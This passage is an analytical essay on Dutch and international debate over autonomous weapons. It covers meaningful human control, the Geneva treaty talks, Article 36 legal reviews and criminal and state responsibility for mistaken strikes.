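A data link would let a human make the last decision later, as with the cruise missile. But the link is most likely to fail close to enemy air defences, where jamming is common, so someone has to decide in advance whether the weapon should attack or abort if it loses contact. Only the abort setting preserves the possibility of cancelling the attack, but it also lets the enemy defeat the weapon easily by jamming the link.

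### The advisory bodies and the government

In 2021, the AIV and CAVV took a stricter position and called for a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banning weapons that learn their own rules and attack without any possibility of human intervention. They accepted the use of semi-autonomous weapons against combatants, which the ICRC opposes.

"Meaningful human control" has never had an agreed definition. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013 to mean control over individual attacks. The AIV and CAVV took it to mean that the people who decide on a weapon's use have sufficient and effective control, and understand the information and the setting well enough to judge whether the use is lawful. They left open whether the power to block an attack is enough or whether a person must approve specific targets. Roorda agreed with the components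 that other writers had listed, but thought the concept redundant because the lawful use of any weapon already requires them.

Although the advisers called for a ban, they, like van den Boogaard and Roorda, spread control over the whole chain, from design and procurement to deployment, and thought that it should come earlier the more autonomous the weapon is. Their criteria for regulation include the type of target, the duration and the area, because civilians may enter the area while the weapon is active. They disagreed with Roorda about control after launch. They wanted operators to be able to monitor a weapon remotely and intervene, especially if it may kill, which the brigade's weapon would not allow. They also wanted designers to make a weapon deactivate itself if it runs for longer or over a larger area than planned.

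It is less clear that the ban would cover this weapon. Nobody can recall it, which suggests the highest level of autonomy on the advisers' scale, which they took from Noel Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini. But the weapon matches signals to a fixed profile and does not learn, and the advisers classed the similar Harpy as semi-autonomous.

Replying for the government in June 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, adopted the recommendation for a ban "in full". They acknowledged that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted to clarify existing law and were not ready to embrace a ban. Their conditions were that the ban must not cover the Goalkeeper or the Patriot air-defence system, and that the armed forces must remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. The ministers wanted to separate weapons that forces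 can use under existing law from those that they cannot, without making the second group so small that the ban has no practical effect.

They also declined to define meaningful human control, because a missile coming in over the open sea calls for a different degree of control than a chaotic fight in a crowded city. They preferred to speak of preserving human judgement, and called the advisers' criteria a good basis for regulation. The letter is broad enough that one official could defend the twenty-minute search and another could reject it.

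### Van den Boogaard on what algorithms may not decide

Van den Boogaard wrote *Warning! Obstacles Ahead!* in a personal capacity in March 2024, when he had been on the Dutch delegation to the Geneva expert group for four years. He thought states had used "meaningful human control" mainly as a "lightning conductor". They could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, so they tried to agree on how much human control its lawful use requires, but failed to agree on that too.

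He himself thought that algorithms should not make some decisions in some contexts, such as taking precautions and applying the proportionality rule in a complex, changing environment where civilians are present. He was also concerned about self-learning systems, because people may be unable to predict what they will do. He saw little difficulty with anti-missile weapons in unpopulated areas, partly because people have addressed questions of judgement and control long before launch.

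Roorda called the debate about whether robots could ever make these assessments "both speculative and irrelevant". Van den Boogaard's 2024 position is compatible with Roorda's view, since a person can make the assessment before launch, but he put more weight on places where conditions change quickly. He would presumably object to a two-hour search of the whole village. It is unclear from the post whether a commander's judgement remains valid for twenty minutes on open ground.

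He also doubted that a ban would add much. States might end up prohibiting only autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with IHL, which are already prohibited. Such a protocol would fit in one sentence and would leave the harder task of regulating all the others. The same objection applies to the Dutch government's proposal, which also draws its dividing line at existing law. A ban could still have some value if it made states say which weapons they think it covers.

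### Geneva after the November 2026 decision

The expert group has worked for some years with a "two-tier approach", which France and Germany introduced in 2021. It would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, turned the discussions into a draft called the rolling text. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) described the changes In den Bosch presented to observers on 28 January 2026.

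The chair moved the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. If the law already requires control over the effects of force, as van den Boogaard and Roorda argue, the phrase belongs with existing law. Moving it makes it easier for a state to treat it as a new obligation that binds only those who accept it. The same part would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures, much as the Dutch ministers had wanted for research. Some observers called this a loophole.

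In January, Human Rights Watch objected to the deletion of a passage in an earlier version that called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. It wanted the passage restored and an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, though it did not insist on that term. It also complained that the first five paragraphs of the part on prohibitions largely repeat existing IHL, as van den Boogaard had expected two years earlier.

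The objection about predictability is strong, and those who rely on decisions before launch have the most reason to share it. An operator who watches the weapon and can stop it may catch some surprises, but a commander who can't call it back has only a forecast, and has no basis for one if the weapon's effects are unpredictable.

States then had to decide what to do with the draft at the convention's review conference, from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries proposed finishing a protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the two years. The ICRC still used the older phrase in the full title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) and urged states to preserve "meaningful human control". Halfway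 through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding text in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

That was not enough, because all 128 parties have to agree. The talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, after Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. States instead adopted a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) called the result a minimal consensus.

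The new mandate goes a little further than the one van den Boogaard described in 2024, which asked the group to formulate only "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States have now agreed to write the instrument, but its legal force is still undecided, and any party can still block a binding text. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Hoekstra and Ollongren considered this in 2022 but preferred to stay within the convention, because they doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would be effective.

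## Legal review of new weapons and responsibility for harm

States that have joined Additional Protocol I already have to review new weapons, regardless of the new Geneva mandate. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A ministry developing target-recognition software should therefore consider the legal questions while its engineers can still change the design. A ministry that buys a finished weapon abroad must complete its own review, even if the seller's government has already done one.

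In 2015, the AIV and CAVV said IHL bans a weapon outright if its users cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, if it causes combatants unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can control its effects. Bacteriological weapons fall under the first ban, and lasers that cause permanent blindness under the second. Their example for the third was a computer virus that knocks out the communications of both an army and the emergency services. They saw no reason to think autonomous weapons as a class fall under any of these bans, so reviewers have to judge each weapon separately.

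Reviewers assess a weapon in general because they cannot know where commanders will later use it. The people who plan an attack must judge that specific use under Article 57. This division works well for a rifle, which behaves much the same everywhere. But an autonomous weapon's surroundings largely determine what it hits, so an approval is of little use unless the reviewers state where, and against what, they expect forces to use the weapon.

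### The Dutch commission

In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Defence carries out these reviews, and the academy is not among the listed participants. Hans Boddens Hosang, the ministry's head of international law and secretary of its review commission, gave the fullest public account in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), tracing the commission back to 1978. Its current mandate is in a ministerial decision, the *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (2014), published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant. The commission advises the minister on whether acquiring, possessing or using any non-nuclear weapon is compatible with international law, including law that is still developing.

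*Article 36 Reviews*, a slide presentation by Boddens Hosang (2020), describes two levels of review, a working group and a commission. The working group collects data from manufacturers, other states, academic publications and tests, and drafts an opinion. The ministry's legal directorate chairs the group, and the other members come from the armed services, the military health organisation, the policy staff and the ammunition service. The draft then goes to the commission, which the Chief of Defence chairs. Both bodies decide by consensus, and the minister makes the final decision.

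The commission decides by consensus, so a lawyer or doctor among its members can hold up an approval. But all the members belong to the defence organisation, and the chair is the country's highest-ranking officer, whose forces want the weapon. Boddens Hosang listed "independence and integrity" among the challenges of the work.

The ministry did not publish the opinions before a review of the old ones began in 2019, on the commission's advice. When the review ended in 2020, the minister was advised to release almost all the old opinions and to publish new ones whenever possible. The ministry can still black out commercial secrets and information whose release would harm national security or relations with other states.

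None of the opinions numbered 21 to 25 concerns a weapon that selects its own targets, so they don't show how Dutch reviewers would reason about one. The closest is probably *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022), by the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik, on a kit that adds laser guidance to the Apache helicopter's unguided rockets. The working group first considered distinction and proportionality. It concluded that the kit makes the law easier to obey because it makes the rockets more accurate and lowers the risk to civilians.

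It then turned to an American army memorandum with a warning about the settings. If the crew makes a mistake with these while loading the rockets, the guidance does not work and the rocket follows a different path from an ordinary unguided one. The group thought this could turn the rocket into an indiscriminate weapon. It noted that an Article 36 review covers only the weapon as such and leaves out misuse and inexpert use, but it considered the problem too important to pass over. It approved the kit on condition that the armed forces put safeguards in place to ensure that crews set the rockets carefully and check the settings. (It also asked for further assessment of health and environmental effects.)

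Reviewers could write a similar condition for an autonomous weapon, such as requiring two people to check the target profile and search area before launch, but the evidence would be harder to collect. The Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik listed three references, one of them a Wikipedia article, for its opinion on a guidance kit for artillery shells. Such references may be enough for a device whose workings are well known, but a reviewer could not learn from them how often a particular piece of software confuses a tractor with a tank.

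Parliament receives its information separately. The Netherlands (2019) told the Geneva expert group that when the ministry informs parliament about buying weapons with autonomous functions, it explicitly mentions what the review found about meaningful human control. State Secretary Visser devoted three sentences to such control in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Materieelprojecten* (2021), a letter to parliament about replacing the Goalkeeper. If the threat leaves little time to react, the crew can set the new missiles and guided shells to respond automatically once the commander approves, as it already can with the Goalkeeper. Visser concluded that there was therefore meaningful human control, but did not mention the review commission.

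Visser's argument depends on the commander's decision to switch on the automatic mode. That decision may well be enough against missiles over the open sea. But the navy also wants to use the system in coastal waters and against fast attack boats, some with people on board. Visser did not explicitly limit the automatic mode to missiles, and the letter does not show whether the reviewers had considered fishing boats.

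A later letter from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Materieelprojecten* (2025), announced the purchase of 22 Skyranger 30 anti-drone guns without mentioning legal review or human control. It does not describe any autonomous functions either, so the ministry may have seen no reason to raise the subject. The ministry combined two stages of its procurement procedure to sign the first contracts within months. Purchases at that speed leave reviewers little time, and Boddens Hosang named the timing of reviews as one of the difficulties.

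### Software that changes after approval

Under the Dutch procedure, the commission reviews every weapon introduced since 2000 and every modification that changes the effect on the target. The test for modifications is sensible for ammunition, since it requires another review for a new fuse or a heavier warhead but not for new paint.

A weapon that keeps learning in service may change what it attacks without anyone ordering a modification. If "effect on the target" covers only what happens to whatever the weapon hits, such a change does not count, because the warhead is the same. The purpose of the rule suggests that it should count. But the commission would first have to hear about the change, and although it can start a review itself, it normally relies on someone requesting one.

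Freezing the software before approval solves only part of the problem. Suppose reviewers test a weapon on 300 civilian vehicles and it attacks none of them. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the reviewers have fairly good grounds to believe that the rate is lower. But that belief holds only for vehicles and surroundings like those in the test. If the army tests the weapon in a desert and then sends it to farmland full of combine harvesters, the error rate may be far higher, yet the Dutch rule does not require a new review because the weapon has not been modified. If the software does change, the 300 trials provide little evidence about the new version, and the testers have to start again.

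Conditions attached to a weapon's approval can address its use in new surroundings, provided commanders know the conditions. The AIV and CAVV wanted the Article 36 procedure designed so that commanders can take on their responsibilities properly. For software that keeps learning, the safest answer is to forbid changes while it is in service or to treat each update as a new weapon. Forbidding changes gives up much of the military benefit of learning, and reviewing every update could overwhelm a commission that reaches every decision by consensus.

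### Whether national reviews are enough

The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, welcomed better reviews but argued in a 2016 briefing paper that they cannot settle the question of autonomous weapons. Only a state considering such a weapon reviews it. That state need not tell anyone the outcome, no international body checks its work, and other countries have no formal way to object. Fewer than thirty states were known to have a review procedure. The group also saw no evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon, although secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

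The group mainly objected that reviewers have no agreed standard for how much human control the law requires. Lawyers in different countries could therefore reach different conclusions about the same weapon, and each approval would make the next one easier. The group cited the ICRC's view that states cannot leave such fundamental questions "solely" to national reviews.

Dutch practice addresses some of these criticisms. The working group includes doctors and weapons specialists, whereas the advocacy group Article 36 had complained that most known review teams consist largely of lawyers. The ministry also now publishes opinions. The Dutch delegation to Geneva presented the review as one of several safeguards, alongside the targeting process and commanders' responsibility. On this view, a review does not have to anticipate every misuse, because the people who plan an attack have to assess the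 weapon again.

The reply is weaker on the missing standard. The delegation wanted meaningful human control to play an important role in reviews. Defence Minister Kamp went further in a set of parliamentary questions and answers, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (Boswijk and Kamp, 2021), writing that weapons that lack such control cannot be used lawfully and are therefore already banned in effect. Ministers later declined to define the term, so the commission has to apply a criterion that has no official definition, even though it could decide whether a weapon is lawful.

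The organisation Article 36 and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School studied how British and European authorities regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. In their early findings, they favoured reviews in several phases, a new review automatically triggered by new evidence of harm, and independent bodies to enforce the rules. Automatic repeat reviews would particularly suit learning systems, because they do not depend on a ministry deciding that it has bought something new.

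The Geneva draft could make reviews look less binding than they are. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected that the part on preventing harm throughout a weapon's life opens with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". It wanted the phrase deleted so that these provisions would carry the same weight as the rest of the text. The part covers weapons reviews, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires the Protocol's parties to carry out. A government could use the wording to argue that it had accepted reviews only as good practice. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires states outside the Protocol to carry out reviews.

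### Who answers for a mistaken strike

A review can reduce mistakes, but some weapons will still hit the wrong target. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that nobody can be held responsible for the result when a weapon selects its own targets, which would leave an accountability gap. The AIV and CAVV replied that responsibility shifts to the earlier decision to deploy the weapon. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), the ministers of foreign affairs and defence at the time, regarded the advisers' conclusions as support for existing policy.

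Even if a strike can be traced to a person, a court may not be able to hold that person liable. Suppose the brigade with the loitering weapon is Dutch and fighting abroad. The weapon detects a civilian weather radar inside its search area, the radar's signal matches the target profile, and the strike kills two technicians.

State responsibility is the easiest form to establish because it requires no guilty individual. If the staff could have found the weather radar on a public map and did not look, they failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the Netherlands is responsible for that breach. The AIV and CAVV add that a state must buy its weapons from reliable producers and test them adequately. A ministry that never tested the weapon on civilian radars could therefore be at fault even if the brigade acted properly. This would resemble a precedent they mention, in which a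 claims commission held Eritrea responsible for bombing Mekele airport because it had sent "utterly inexperienced" pilots.

This route has limits too. States bring international claims against other states, so the technicians' government would have to bring one, while their families would have to sue in a civil court. If the radar was new and unmapped, and everyone took every feasible precaution, the Netherlands may not have broken any rule. The families would then have no claim based on a breach, even if it was clear that a Dutch weapon killed the technicians.

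The commander's criminal liability depends on what the commander knew. A commander who chose the weather station as the target has committed a war crime, and the AIV and CAVV note that the weapon's settings could help prove intent. Dutch law also covers a person who knowingly accepts a substantial risk that the crime will result. A commander who knew that the weapon confuses weather radars with military ones, knew that a weather radar stood in the area and launched anyway may therefore be guilty. The advisers thought a court could infer such acceptance if a commander uses a weapon in a kind of situation it was not developed for, or leaves it to badly trained operators. The conditions in a weapon's review could also be used as evidence, because a commander who has read them can hardly deny knowing the risk.

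The same commander would probably escape conviction at the International Criminal Court. Article 30 of its statute requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence, this means the commander must at least be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If the weapon makes this mistake once in twenty launches, the commander knows only that it might happen. Scholars and judges disagree about whether Article 30 also covers accepting a risk. The AIV and CAVV reported that the prevailing view is that it does not, and conceded that this would leave a gap. They relied on national law to fill it, which works only if a national prosecutor brings the case.

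The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but it also shows how responsibility can be spread thinly across an army. With a hundred launches at that rate, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Each commander took a small risk, but the ministry that supplied the weapons could be almost certain that somebody would die by mistake. Criminal law is poorly suited to this problem because it deals with one person's decision at a time, and the state's duty to test its weapons is a better fit.

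The advisers' claim that there is no gap in responsibility is hardest to defend when a commander is careless. They wrote that a commander is liable if they "knows, or should have known" that a deployment could lead to war crimes, but they also described recklessness under Dutch law as *knowingly* accepting the risk. An officer who should have read the test report but didn't has not knowingly accepted the risk. The officer's service may discipline them, but under the advisers' definition of recklessness, it is doubtful that a war crimes prosecution would succeed.

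Command responsibility covers superiors who should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. The AIV and CAVV rejected its use for the weapon itself, because a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot be punished. In the weather radar case, command responsibility therefore applies only if a human subordinate committed a crime. If a battery commander had recklessly launched these weapons near weather stations for weeks, and the brigade commander had seen the reports and done nothing, the brigade commander could be held responsible. The advisers expected difficulty where operators understand the weapon much better than their superior does, because it is then harder to show what the superior should have noticed.

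The academy's lawyers have played only a small visible part in this debate. Gill helped to write the 2015 report, which cited Roorda in its warning that commanders may be liable if they use a complex weapon whose reactions they cannot foresee. Roorda and van den Boogaard emphasise decisions made before launch. This fits the idea of a shift in responsibility, but it does not resolve how a court should treat an officer who was merely careless.

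### Finding out what went wrong

These forms of responsibility are of little use if investigators cannot reconstruct the strike. After a Dutch mission, the government sends parliament an evaluation that mentions the rules of engagement and how often troops used their weapons. Investigators cannot tell from such an evaluation why a particular weapon selected a weather radar as its target.

Ilse Verdiesen, a serving lieutenant colonel, addressed this problem in a doctoral thesis that she defended in Delft in April 2024. The thesis was not academy research. According to TU Delft's *Human oversight necessary for weapon systems with artificial intelligence* (2024), her framework assigns responsibility for the weapon's actions by identifying a human supervisor. In a simulation, she programmed criteria relevant to military operations, such as the boundaries of the area, places to avoid and weather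 conditions. The supervisor can check whether the weapon kept to them and, if it did not, have someone investigate.

This would help if the weapon had flown outside its search area. In the weather radar case, it stayed within the area and time limit and attacked a signal that matched its profile, so the supervisor would find that it had met every such criterion. The mistake was in the choice of profile and area. A list of places to avoid would have prevented the strike only if somebody had known about the radar and listed it. Naming a supervisor also does not give that person the power to stop an attack, and it would be unfair to blame someone who could only watch.

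In his Radboud University master's thesis, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) examined how well Verdiesen's framework would suit the Royal Netherlands Army. He analysed three policy documents and interviewed eleven people in operational, legal and technical roles. He found that IHL and clear lines of responsibility are part of the army's culture, but that autonomous weapons expose three weaknesses. Thorough Article 36 reviews in advance are feasible only to a limited extent, the weapons cannot reliably comply with IHL in the targeting tasks delegated to them, and accountability erodes in reviews after their use.

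Schipper considered the framework useful for locating gaps in oversight, though it does not prescribe how to close them. He combined it with the Glassbox Framework, which translates norms into behaviour that people can observe and audit. The combination also helped only in part, because distinction and proportionality are hard to express as observable behaviour. He therefore called for continuous testing, better control of data and closer cooperation with manufacturers.

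Eleven interviews in one army are thin evidence, and many of the answers must have been about weapons the army did not yet have. Still, the interviewees are the kind of people who would have to make oversight work. Schipper's conclusion that accountability erodes is compatible with the view of the AIV and CAVV that it only shifts, because the advisers asked who should answer for a strike, while Schipper asked whether the army could establish afterwards what had happened.

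The advisers and Schipper also defined autonomous weapons differently. The advisers used a narrow definition and accepted that a true responsibility gap could arise with systems that adapt and attack targets nobody had anticipated, though they thought such systems unlikely for decades. Schipper's broader definition includes weapons that can change their own rules of behaviour. The advisers' argument that responsibility always leads back to the decision to deploy is much weaker for those weapons, because the person who made that decision may have been unable to foresee the attack.
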